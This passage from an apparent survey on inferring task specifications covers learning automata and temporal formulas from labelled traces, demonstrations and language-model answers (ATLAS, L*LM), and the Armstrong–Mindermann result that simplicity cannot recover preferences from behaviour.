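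The ranking now affects mainly the number of questions. If each question could eliminate half of the remaining candidates, a task with a description of s bits would take about s questions. Three deliveries in any order would take about 200 questions with transition tables and 27 with temporal formulas. "Eventually an odd number of the three propositions hold" would take about 18 with tables and more than 60 with formulas. In practice, questions rarely divide the candidates so evenly, and a designer will stop answering long before 200. When the questions stop early, the ranking again determines what the learner returns.

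Designers can also supply information about the form of the answer. Zhang and colleagues describe an analyst studying an algorithm for two processes that share a resource. The analyst wants to learn that the two processes must never be in the critical section, the part of the program that uses the resource, at the same time. But the first process starts at the same line of code in every run, so the statement "the first process is at that line at the start" fits every recorded run, however many the analyst collects.

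Their tool, ATLAS, lets the user add constraints. The analyst asks for a formula that begins with G, contains no other temporal operator, and mentions the two critical-section propositions as often as possible. ATLAS then returns G ¬(cs₀ ∧ cs₁), the rule the analyst wanted. But the constraints already contain much of the answer, and writing them takes some knowledge of logic. Zhang and colleagues intend the tool mainly for experts and for people who build other tools on it.

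Ordinary language asks less of the designer. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L\*LM*, combine a written description of a task with demonstrations. At each round, the algorithm works as follows:

1. A SAT-based learner finds the two smallest DFAs that fit the current labelled traces.
2. The algorithm picks a trace on which they differ.
3. A language model reads the description and says whether the trace is a positive example. It must end its response with "yes", "no" or "unsure".
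4. A yes or no becomes a new labelled trace, and the learner ignores "unsure".

DISS runs as an outer loop around this procedure and adds traces that it derives from the demonstrations. The test used the windy grid from the original DISS experiment, the same rules about lava, recharging and drying off, and two demonstrations. The language model was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. The researchers varied the number of questions per DISS iteration from 0 to 32 and gave the model either all three rules or only the first two. They also ran the experiment without the "unsure" answer, and with Angluin's algorithm instead of the SAT-based learner.

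With no questions (DISS alone), the search never found a DFA that scored as well as the true one within the iteration limit. More questions generally led to better scores, and many runs found exactly the right DFA. Even with all three rules in the prompt, the search needed 5 to 15 iterations to learn a good DFA, so the demonstrations still mattered. Leaving out the drying rule made little difference to the SAT-based learner, apparently because the demonstrations supplied that rule. Allowing "unsure" as an answer improved the results, especially with Angluin's algorithm. The researchers suggest that many of that algorithm's questions were inconsequential, but that an invented answer to one could make the DFA larger than necessary.

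This is encouraging evidence, but it comes from one task in one grid, and newer language models might need fewer demonstrations. The main results are scores, not the percentage of runs that recovered the task. The score adds the size of the DFA to how surprising the demonstrations are, so it partly assumes the ranking in question.

Instructions can also be ambiguous. Under the third rule in the prompt, a robot that visits water must visit a drying tile before recharging. Read literally, this permits drying, then water, then recharging. The true DFA rejects that order because the robot is wet again when it recharges. A language model usually resolves such cases by relying on what people normally mean, which helps when the designer wants something normal. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues warn that the model's hidden biases could also enter the task this way.

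### Preferences and planning

Demonstrations raise a further problem because they show what someone did, not what would have counted as success. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer can use simplicity to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour. They assume the observer knows the person's whole policy π, meaning the action the person would take in every situation. The observer has to explain π using a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

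Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, since a planner can simply output π whatever the reward is. One might hope that a preference for simple pairs would exclude such explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann consider three of them:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner always outputs π.
- The reward is 1 for each action that π prescribes and 0 for any other, and the planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
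- The reward is −1 for each action that π prescribes and 0 for any other, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity. In the simplest compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the three explanations above. If the programming language needs at most c extra bits for these steps, each explanation is at most c bits more complex than the simplest possible one. More data can't help, because the observer already knows the entire policy.

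A second result comes from reversing both parts of the true pair. The new reward function is the opposite of the true one, and the new planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, so the behaviour stays the same. This pair is also within c bits of the true one, but it attributes the opposite preferences to the person.

Like every result about Kolmogorov complexity, the theorem depends on the language, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the claim to languages in which c is reasonably small. They also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the three explanations above, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, it would have to account for why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

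The reversal applies almost exactly to tasks. Exchanging the accepting and rejecting states of a DFA gives the opposite task, with the same number of states and edges. Putting ¬ in front of a temporal formula adds one node. Suppose a courier walks down the corridor and delivers the parcel, the mail and the coffee, in that order. The courier may want to make all three deliveries and plan well, or may want to avoid completing them and plan so badly that it completes them anyway. None of the three rankings gives much reason to prefer the first explanation.

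Methods that learn from demonstrations avoid this by fixing the planner in advance. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, assume a demonstrator who tends to choose actions that make success more likely. They look for the task that maximises the product of its prior probability and the probability that such a demonstrator would have produced the observed behaviour. In their example, wind blows an agent off course and it never reaches the yellow tile, but its attempted moves still suggest that it wanted to reach yellow and avoid red.

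The assumption about planning also counts against the explanation that the agent wants nothing. In this model, an agent with no preference among four directions chooses each with equal probability, so any particular sequence of 15 moves has a chance of about one in a billion. But the assumption can be wrong. If a demonstrator habitually forgets to dry off before recharging, the learner may conclude that drying off isn't part of the task.

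Even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour doesn't determine what the person wants, but correct labels on every trace would determine the task. Each label records whether a trace belongs to the task, so inferring the task doesn't require a model of a planner. The opposite task gets every label wrong, so a single labelled trace rules it out. Finitely many labels still leave many candidates, but each wrong candidate differs from the intended task on some trace, and labelling that trace eliminates it.

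Marking traces is also a human behavior, however, so the learner has to assume that the marks are right. If a designer confused the two buttons and reversed every mark, the data would fit the opposite task perfectly, and the automaton for that task would be no larger than the one for the intended task. A designer can check this assumption by looking at a single marked trace, which isn't true of an assumption about how someone plans.
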